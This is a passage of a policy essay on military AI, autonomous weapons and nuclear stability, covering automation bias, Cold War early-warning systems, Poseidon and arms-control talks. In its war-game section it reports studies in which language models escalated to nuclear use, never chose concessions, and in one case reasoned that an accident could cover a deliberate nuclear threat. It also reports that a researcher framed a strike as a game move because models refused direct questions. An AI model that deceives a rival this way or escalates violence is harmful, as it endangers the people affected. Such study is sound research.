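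More human control would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### How far people trust a machine

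The Patriot case illustrates automation bias, and the Vincennes case illustrates its opposite, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn measured both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

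People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow its advice, those with a little knowledge were overconfident, and at the highest levels of knowledge the bias levelled off. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the description made the adviser sound competent. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course on a new system could leave an operator with the level of knowledge at which the bias is worst.

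In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately and showed less automation bias, which supports Horowitz's hope that training can reduce the danger.

This is only modest support, however. The civilians answered at least about two years before the cadets, so the cadets had had more time to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Neither group faced the time pressure of a missile attack, and earlier research suggests that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

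More accurate machines may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who checks 20 identifications a day would see about two mistakes a day from a system that is right 90% of the time, and would learn to look for them. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, a mistake would come once every 50 days on average, and the operator may have stopped looking by then.

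Militaries already rely on this kind of trust in war. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, where it gave commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer still orders the attack. But 20 people can check far less than 2,000 could, and much of the remaining human control consists of trusting the system's output.

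### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have run war games in which AI models play the leaders instead of humans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the early studies. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

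In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between better models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

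Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the model that had made the choice knew it was a mistake. Most games had at least one accident. In several of them, Claude reasoned that its own accident could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the rival might see both as parts of one plan. This is the opposite of a government using a malfunction as an excuse for peace. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once,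 and accidents caused it twice by escalating very severe choices by GPT-5.2.

### What deadlines did to the models

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two. On Payne's scale, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's stayed near 850. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This change in its behavior also changed which models won.

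| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.)

In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2's threats tended to go further than its actions, and had predicted a conventional attack. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline.

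Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but did not give the models less time to think, and the models went through the same steps of reasoning on each turn. The result is therefore not proof that speed makes crises more violent. The deadlines gave a losing side a last chance, and it had little to fear from using it because the game ended before anyone could retaliate. A real leader who launches missiles on the last day of an ultimatum still has to face the consequences.

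Two other features of the design weaken the result. Payne tied the deadlines to particular stories, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, and so could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. GPT-5.2's reputation for passivity is also based on only four open-ended games against other models, three of them against Claude.

The finding is still relevant to the fear of losing by waiting. A government that expects to lose its drone force tomorrow also has one last chance to use it, even if it has all day to decide. Payne's games suggest that an AI adviser might push such a government towards violence after recommending patience for weeks. They do not test what happens when leaders have three minutes to decide instead of three hours.

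### How much the question matters

Two studies from August 2026 show that a model's choice depends strongly on how researchers ask. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, for example that the country's survival was at stake. Each of eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

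In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58%, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9%. An average can therefore hide occasional extreme choices by a model that usually avoids escalation.

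All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would produce about the same figure, so this result doesn't show that the answers were close to random. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%, so the answers to some prompts were much less stable than an 85% rate suggests. A general who asked for advice only once would not know whether the answer was typical.

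In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language used to test nine AI models. The models advised a nuclear-armed country on the final move in a contest with a rival that had only conventional forces and could not retaliate against a nuclear strike. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When a launch was the only way to win, the rates were similar, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese.

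The language Claude reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test, Touchent told Claude which language to think in. With the prompt in English, it launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. In the ordinary English runs of the scenario in which Claude's side was winning, it launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

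This fits a hypothesis, cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), that highly abstract, computer-assisted war games lead to more escalation because they hide the human cost. Touchent's game was very abstract. The models were told that their leaders expected to win, and the decision was presented as a move in a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

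All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in 93–100% of Touchent's runs, used nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's open-ended games, and chose a nuclear threat or strike at most 23% of the time in the benchmark. The same model can look reckless or restrained depending on the rules, the opponent and the available choices. None of these figures estimates how likely it would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

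### Why a weapon's software is a different case

A language model playing a president reads a description of a crisis and writes a response. The software that selects a drone's target usually has a much narrower task. It uses images or radar signals to estimate the probability that an object is a tank, for example, then applies a set of rules. The rules might allow an attack only if the probability is above 90%, the object is inside a certain area and the mission's time limit has not passed.

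A drone's targeting software does not take into account a rival's past bluffs or an ultimatum that expires tonight. It makes other kinds of mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a tank or glare for the flash of a launch. How readily it attacks depends heavily on a confidence threshold that people set. If they raise the threshold from 90% to 99%, the drone will make fewer false attacks but miss more real targets. What chatbots say about deterrence therefore reveals little about how such a drone will behave.

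Evidence about flash wars would have to come from testing the weapons' own software. Engineers could run two sides' targeting and response rules against each other thousands of times, with false signals and broken communications, and count how often an exchange of fire escalates. Rival governments have little reason to share their software for such a test, but a state could run its own against a range of guesses about the other side's.

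The studies of language models, including Payne's games, are more relevant to the advice leaders receive than to how automated weapons can go wrong, for which the Patriot accidents remain the better guide. Armed forces are starting to use AI to summarise intelligence and suggest plans, and a model that never suggests concessions could narrow the choices a tired leader considers. The studies would become more relevant to weapons if a military let a language model direct a swarm, because the model would then choose when and how hard to attack.

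## What autonomy does to nuclear stability

A conventionally armed drone can affect nuclear deterrence if it makes a state doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future? The Impact of Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, examined how this could happen. They expected states to accept autonomy in conventional weapons sooner than in nuclear ones.

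Many second-strike forces survive by hiding. Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. Drones and seabed sensors might find both if software can sort the data fast enough. A state that expected its own forces to be found would stand to lose much more by waiting, which would make an early attack more tempting.

### Finding a mobile launcher and destroying it

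The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Part of their case relies on satellites that pass over an enemy's roads every 24 minutes and long-range drones that watch from farther away. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that such surveillance is enough, because an attacker has to hit a launcher as well as see it.

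Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher, the attacker needs five minutes to process the picture and give the order, and a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. In those 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker would need more than 40 warheads to cover the circle. The road network limits where the launcher could be, but decoys and tunnels make it harder to find.

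Autonomous weapons could remove most of this delay. An armed drone circling overhead could attack a launcher within a minute of recognising it, without sending a picture to anyone. But many such drones would have to survive for days at the same time over well-defended territory. Ukraine's surprise attack on Russian air bases in 2025 was easier because the bombers stood in the open at known locations.

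A disarming strike also has to destroy nearly all of the target's launchers. If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is below 1%. At 99% per launcher, that chance is only 37%. Since one surviving missile could destroy a city, an attacker has good reason to hold back. The state under threat may find this less reassuring, especially if it thinks missile defences could stop the missiles from its surviving launchers.

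### Tracking submarines

To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to detect it, identify it, fix its position and track it until a weapon arrives. This can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones are poorly suited to the job because they have little power and short-range sensors. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay at sea for very long periods, but they are too slow to follow a submarine.

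A sensor with a range of five kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching a million square kilometres, roughly 1% of the Atlantic, takes at least 12,700 sensors. If the vehicles carrying them spend half their time travelling or recharging, the navy needs twice as many. A submarine moving at ten kilometres an hour would leave each sensor's range within an hour, and the next sensor would have to pick it up.

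The sensors also have to transmit their data. Underwater signals travel only short distances at low data rates, so a large network needs relays on or above the surface, which an enemy can jam or sink. Better software helps separate a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, but it doesn't increase the range of radio signals in salt water.

Monitoring narrow passages would take fewer sensors. But according to the 2019 paper, only British and Chinese submarines had to pass through them to bring their main targets within range. China also has land-based mobile missiles that can reach the same targets. Britain has no such alternative, although it can send other ships to destroy the sensors or confuse them with decoys.

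An attacker would also have to find all the submarines at nearly the same time, because the loss of one would alert the others. Suppose four are at sea and each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success. The chance of destroying one submarine is 41%, and the chance of destroying all four is about 3%. If AI raised every step to 95%, the chance of destroying all four would be 44%. The submarines are therefore well protected as long as several steps stay difficult, but that protection could weaken fast if all four steps became easier at once.

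Recent writers disagree about whether that will happen. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez that AI cannot give a country total dominance while its rivals keep a secure second strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, is more pessimistic. Yet the attack it describes would require many things to go right at once. The attacker must prevent a launch on warning, track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, and do much the same to the mobile launchers.

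The sceptics are more convincing for now because of the physical obstacles. In his 2026 article, Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI software has since advanced that quickly, but it is only one of the things a disarming strike requires.

Leaders may also react to a capability that doesn't exist. A government that wrongly believes its rival can find its submarines may put its missiles on higher alert or authorize more people to launch them.

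### Losing a conventional war too quickly

The speed of autonomous weapons could put pressure on a government's nuclear decisions even if nobody uses them to hunt for its nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its army, capital and communications within a day may worry that it will have no time to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons.

A state that fears an attack on its leaders could prepare to launch on warning, before the attacker's weapons arrive. It could also pre-delegate, giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, such as losing contact with the capital. Both measures make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but they also make mistakes more likely. If ten commanders have this permission and each has a 0.5% chance of misreading a crisis and firing, the chance that at least one does is about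 5%.

Horowitz doubts that a fast defeat would change as much as this suggests. Nuclear war plans often assume that a conventional war has already gone badly and that leaders have little time, so governments with such plans have prepared for something similar. A state that has lost its army can also still make a powerful threat if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. His argument is weaker for a state whose nuclear forces depend on the same headquarters and radio links as its army, because losing these could disable both forces.

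In Laird's Baltic scenario, NATO deliberately attacks such shared command posts. Autonomous weapons could also attack them by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues describe a weapon that hits part of a regional command network without anyone realising that it connects to the nuclear one. An automated cyber tool could also enter a nuclear network by accident. A third country might hack one side's weapons and use them to attack such a target, hoping that its two enemies would fight each other.

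Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the fear of such attacks could itself be destabilizing. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) reports their view that a state may cut the number of steps needed for a counterattack if it believes its command system is vulnerable to AI. Having fewer steps also leaves fewer chances to catch an error.

Autonomy might also push a state towards nuclear weapons if its conventional forces fall far behind its rivals'. In 2009 two Russian strategists wrote that robotic systems could one day have battlefield effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons. A government that faced an army with such systems and had none of its own might threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier. But robotics spreads easily, so it might also help weaker armies catch up, as drones have helped Ukraine's. Their governments might then rely less on nuclear threats.

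### Why an insecure state takes more risks

The 2019 paper's main prediction is that states will accept risky forms of autonomy if they fear losing their second-strike capability. Horowitz centres his 2026 article on the same idea, arguing that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will take with AI in its nuclear forces.

Suppose a system that automates retaliation adds a 0.1% chance each year of an accidental launch. For a secure state that faces a 0.02% yearly chance of a successful disarming attack, the system would halve that chance but add more risk than it removes. An insecure state that faces a 1% chance would be safer overall, because the system would cut that chance to 0.3%.

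| | Yearly chance of disaster without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure state** | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| **Insecure state** | 1% | 0.4% |

If both governments think an accidental launch is as bad as a disarming attack, only the insecure one installs the system. That choice is reasonable from its own point of view, but it also exposes its neighbours to the risk of an accident. A 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental launch adds up to about 5% over 50 years.

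The rule fits some of what states have done. The United States has a large submarine fleet to rely on, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear forces. Russia, which is weaker in conventional weapons, has been more interested in uncrewed nuclear systems. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted. According to the 2019 paper, Chinese officials worried more about missing an American attack than about a false alarm, and China was investing in AI partly for that reason.

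Russia is an awkward example, however, because it has many missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, and by most outside measures it could retaliate. The rule fits Russia only if its leaders' fear matters more than the size of their arsenal. That is plausible, but analysts sometimes infer the fear from the unusual weapons it is supposed to explain, which makes the argument circular. Type of government is another possible explanation. Horowitz thinks autocrats may like automation because fewer officers could then disobey a launch order, and several of the states he considers insecure are also autocracies.

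The large powers may not feel secure enough for the rule to be reassuring. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

A state's insecurity affects how much risk it accepts, but the state also has to judge how well the technology works. Horowitz expects this judgement to go through three stages as people gain experience.

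| Stage | Trust compared with performance | What it predicts for nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust, or the "automation bias" period | Too high | Officers miss the errors of a warning system, or leaders take chances because they think AI has found the enemy's missiles |
| Undertrust, or the "trust gap" period | Too low | Armed forces reject a tool that could expose a false alarm or give leaders more time |
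| Calibration | About right | Both kinds of mistake become least likely |

He considers the first stage the most dangerous, although excitement about a system does little harm if armed forces do not field it.

The model implies that AI could make nuclear war more likely at some times and less likely at others, so pessimists and optimists could both be right. Fast progress might reduce accidents with warning systems but make surveillance more dangerous. The better AI became at finding submarines, the more it would threaten stability.

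Horowitz allows for several exceptions. Some technologies, such as DVD players, spread without a period of hype. Two officers in the same command post may be at different stages if one knows much more about AI than the other. Slightly undertrusting a system that looks for missile attacks might even be useful, because it would encourage an officer to check.

It is harder to see how officers could ever learn how much to trust a system that warns of nuclear attack. Drivers learn this about a navigation app by using it every day and noticing when it is wrong. But a warning system that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since the end of 1945, and would still be useless. Engineers can test a real system's sensors on missile launches, but they can't test them on a surprise attack.

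The model also covers only one state's trust at a time, so it leaves out how two states' mistakes could make each other more dangerous. One government might trust its surveillance too much and act boldly because it thinks it can find its rival's missiles, while the rival trusts its own warning system too little and refuses a tool that could show whether an attack was coming.

Horowitz cautions that armed forces are at such an early stage of using AI that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on nuclear stability. But older forms of automation offer some evidence, because both superpowers used them during the Cold War.

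### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five long-range missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought there was about a 50% chance that the attack was real, but he reported a malfunction to his superiors. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflected from clouds.

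Petrov knew things that the system's warning did not reflect. He later explained that a real American attack would probably have used far more than five missiles. The satellites were also new, and he did not fully trust them. In Horowitz's terms, some undertrust helped prevent a disaster.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, since other officers would have looked for confirmation from ground radars and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch. But tensions were very high that autumn, and a confident report of an attack would have left the leaders only minutes to decide.

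AI could remove this safeguard in two ways. A government that trusted its software might employ fewer watch officers, or none. Or it might keep an officer on duty who, through automation bias, defers to the software. A promise to keep a person on duty would prevent only the first.

Changing how a warning system displays its data could help officers recognize false alarms. The Soviet satellites had detected flashes of light, but Petrov's screen reported a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an officer would be more likely to consider other explanations if the system reported only "flash". But the officer would need longer to interpret that report, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not want to give up the time.

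### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Perimeter system was reportedly designed to allow retaliation even if an American attack had killed the leaders in Moscow. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected them, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time of about 15 minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to officers in an underground bunker. They would launch rockets that sent launch codes to the missile silos as they flew over the country.

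Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this was real. Some said engineers studied a dead hand, and perhaps developed one, but the armed forces never put it into service. Others said it was active, but were unclear about how much it did by itself. Those who denied its existence may have meant either the whole system or only a fully automatic version. By most accounts a person made the final decision, so the evidence does not show that the system could start a nuclear war by itself.

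The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Former officers said it was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones. Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait for proof, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack killed them. If that was its purpose, the automation made launch on warning less necessary, and might have prevented a war after a false alarm like the one in 1983.

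The danger was instead that an accident or a small attack might cause an explosion while communications were down. A few junior officers would then have had to decide, with very little information, whether to start a nuclear war. Their judgement would have mattered much more than Petrov's did.

Some writers want to use automation openly as a threat. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States might need an AI-based system to guarantee a nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The reasoning is the same as for conventional weapons that nobody can call off. It is also similarly difficult to prove to a rival that the threat is real, but a mistake would do far more harm.

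In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes reducing people's role in launch decisions. He thinks the risks to stability probably outweigh the benefits, but he would let the Pentagon use language models to study how crises might escalate. Those studies could also mislead leaders, because the models' choices in simulated crises depended heavily on how the question was worded.

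### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is the clearest case of a state putting a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that can travel for days. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and strike a coast. President Putin announced it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which cannot stop a weapon that travels underwater.

Poseidon now seems to be well advanced, although Horowitz's 2026 article still mentions controversy over whether it exists. In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test in which Poseidon ran on its own reactor for the first time after launch from a submarine. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the Khabarovsk, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, left harbour for sea trials on August 17, 2026. The Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, and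 Russia has begun building a second submarine of the class.

Poseidon is not yet in service. Putin said in July 2026 that the project was in its final stage, as Alexei Petrov (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti. The Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), summarising an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, says the navy may receive the Khabarovsk in the next year or two. The experts it cites expect the first torpedoes to go on patrol before 2030.

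There is no evidence that Poseidon chooses its own targets. If operators assign it a city or port before launch, it is an uncrewed nuclear weapon but not an autonomous one under the Pentagon's definition. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to avoid enemy ships and submarines. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects a much simpler system that follows fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable.

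At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, while a ballistic missile would take about half an hour. The two governments could therefore agree to stop fighting on the first day and still have a nuclear weapon on its way. Engineers could let operators recall it, but radio works badly underwater, and a recall link would also give hackers a way in. Leys's story of the submersibles describes a similar problem, though the target there is a cruiser rather than a city.

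The same slowness makes Poseidon a poor weapon for a surprise attack on American missiles, and it cannot reach targets far inland. Poseidon therefore gives the United States little new reason to strike first. If it reassures Russian leaders that they could always retaliate, it might make them calmer in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues expect only a marginal benefit, because Russia would still worry about the missiles it needs for inland targets.

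Uncrewed bombers could offer similar reassurance. Crews have flown the American B-2 for at most about 40 hours at a time, while a drone that can refuel in the air could stay up for several days, out of reach of an attack on its base. A state with only a few nuclear weapons might find that attractive. But the drone would have no crew on board to stop it after a fault. An American stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, and the incident would have been much more serious if the drone had carried a nuclear bomb. American air force officers have said they want a crew on board for nuclear missions.

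### Pledges to keep people in control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised not to hand decisions about using nuclear weapons to AI. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper in 2022. That year, the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

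Horowitz mentions no such pledge by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. This group includes the state with the most advanced uncrewed nuclear weapon and the two states he thinks might turn to automation because they feel insecure. He expects insecure states to be less willing to join such an agreement, because they may value an automatic trigger more than they fear an accident.

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to all states. According to the United Nations, its resolution demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, including those with AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India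 and Pakistan abstained.

No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, but four had already promised not to automate their weapons, so the vote does not show that all of them want to. The resolution covers whole command systems and also calls for nuclear disarmament, so a government could object to it and still keep its own narrower promise. The vote does show how little these states are willing to accept as a rule for every state. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the nuclear-armed states' commitments as uneven.

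Biden and Xi's agreement was easy to reach because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want. Former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* consider it only a starting point. Neither government can check the other's software, and the agreement does not specify how much time or information the person in control must have.

A state could keep a promise to leave launch decisions to humans and still have a very dangerous nuclear posture. Under launch on warning, a president may have six minutes to decide. Pre-delegation can leave the decision to a colonel who has lost contact with the capital. Even Perimeter had officers in its bunker, according to most accounts.

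The pledges also do not cover the conventional weapons that could cause a nuclear crisis. The United States and China can both keep their promise while their drones follow each other's submarines, or while a swarm attacks a headquarters that happens to control nuclear missiles. A person would still decide whether to launch in response, but might believe the missiles would be destroyed within the hour.

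## Whether states can limit the race or slow a crisis

The four governments that promised to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions gave up little. Governments find it harder to agree on limits for conventional autonomous weapons because armed forces expect to use them, and a government that holds back may lose to one that does not. Altmann and Sauer want states to ban the weapons, while Horowitz puts more hope in dialogue and rules for safe conduct, but both approaches depend on what a rival would accept.

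### A ban and a duty of human control

Altmann and Sauer proposed a binding treaty against deploying or using autonomous weapons. States could add it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Because the ban would apply to a military practice rather than to the technology, an army could still use AI to steer a drone or point out possible targets, but people would have to keep "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets.

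Their precedent is a 1995 protocol that bans lasers designed to blind soldiers but allows other military uses of lasers, such as guiding bombs. States could accept that protocol easily because blinding lasers had little military value, but autonomy is much more useful militarily. Under the proposed ban, a Ukrainian pilot could still pick a target and let software fly the last few hundred metres, but Taiwan would have to give up the long-range drones without a control link that Pettyjohn and Campbell want to use against ships.

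Altmann and Sauer considered weaker measures and rejected them. They thought civilian technology would make a moratorium too easy to break, and that a voluntary code of conduct would do nothing for stability. They also discussed an agreement among the leading military powers to keep swarms apart and rule out attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons, but doubted that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military power. That objection applies even more strongly to their own proposal, under which the same states would lose the swarms altogether.

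A ban has the advantage of a single clear line, which makes a violation easier to condemn. It also looked more achievable in 2017, when Altmann and Sauer wrote that no party to the CCW had argued unambiguously for deploying the weapons, and that there was no clear division yet between states that had them and states that did not. The Pentagon is now creating a command for autonomous warfare, and Sauer has given up on a blanket ban.

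Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for narrower prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The first prohibition answers an ethical objection, but it would do little for crisis stability, because weapons that attack ships, radars and missile launchers would remain legal. The second is more relevant to escalation, though tests on a range cannot show how a swarm will behave against a rival's swarm.

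### Checking software that a rival cannot see

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that inspectors or satellites could count, such as missile silos. Counting does not work for autonomy because it may depend on a single software setting. Altmann and Sauer do not expect any state to let others inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if a state did, it could change the software back within minutes after the inspectors left.

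Even for an honest state, inspection would not settle whether it was complying with a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because it may run a drone capable of full autonomy as a semi-autonomous one. An inspector would find that ability even if the army never used it. A treaty against the ability itself would therefore also ban many drones that people control.

An unverified ban may fail even if both sides would prefer to keep it. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to build machine-speed weapons, each would build them if it thought there was more than a one in eight chance that its rival was doing so. If both signed a ban but each thought there was a one in five chance that the other would cheat, both would build the weapons.

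Altmann and Sauer propose investigating attacks after they happen. Every relevant weapon system would have a "glass box" that recorded its sensor data and the commands between it and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal autonomous attack, it could ask for the record. The accused state would give an encrypted copy to an international monitoring organisation, which would look for evidence that a person had selected the target.

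A state could forge the record before handing it over. As a safeguard, it could send the monitors a digital fingerprint of each record soon after the attack. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the record's contents but no longer matches the record if someone alters even one character. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain, a type of database that resists tampering, might serve this purpose. Neither method would stop a state from feeding the recorder false data.

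Drones that explode on impact create another difficulty because they destroy any recorder on board. The control station can keep a copy of the data it receives, but that copy ends when jamming cuts the link. If the drone then hits a truck, the drone's owner can say that the pilot chose the truck before the link was cut. The monitors would have to find out whether the software switched targets afterward, with no record of those seconds.

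The glass box would work better if monitors could also check randomly chosen attacks. Altmann and Sauer propose checking only suspected cases, so monitors would miss any illegal attack that looked normal from outside. If a state made 1,000 attacks, 20 of them illegally autonomous, and kept honest records, monitors who checked 50 random records would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one violation. Checking 150 would raise the chance to 96%.

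The records could also show how much control people really had. If an operator approved 300 targets in ten minutes, the timestamps would show an average of two seconds per target. States would then have to agree on how many seconds amount to meaningful control. A minimum long enough for real thought would restore much of the delay that autonomy removes, so the states that care most about speed would probably resist it.

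Even a perfect record of what a weapon did would come too late to stop a flash war, but it could help afterwards. In Leys's story of the Turkish jet, a suspected malfunction was enough of an excuse for diplomacy. A government that could quickly prove a malfunction would have a much better excuse, provided it was willing to show a rival how its weapon had failed.

### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

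States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2013. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

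The parties met in Geneva from November 16 and finished early on November 21, after an all-night session. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker overnight. (Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.) At about 2 a.m. the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

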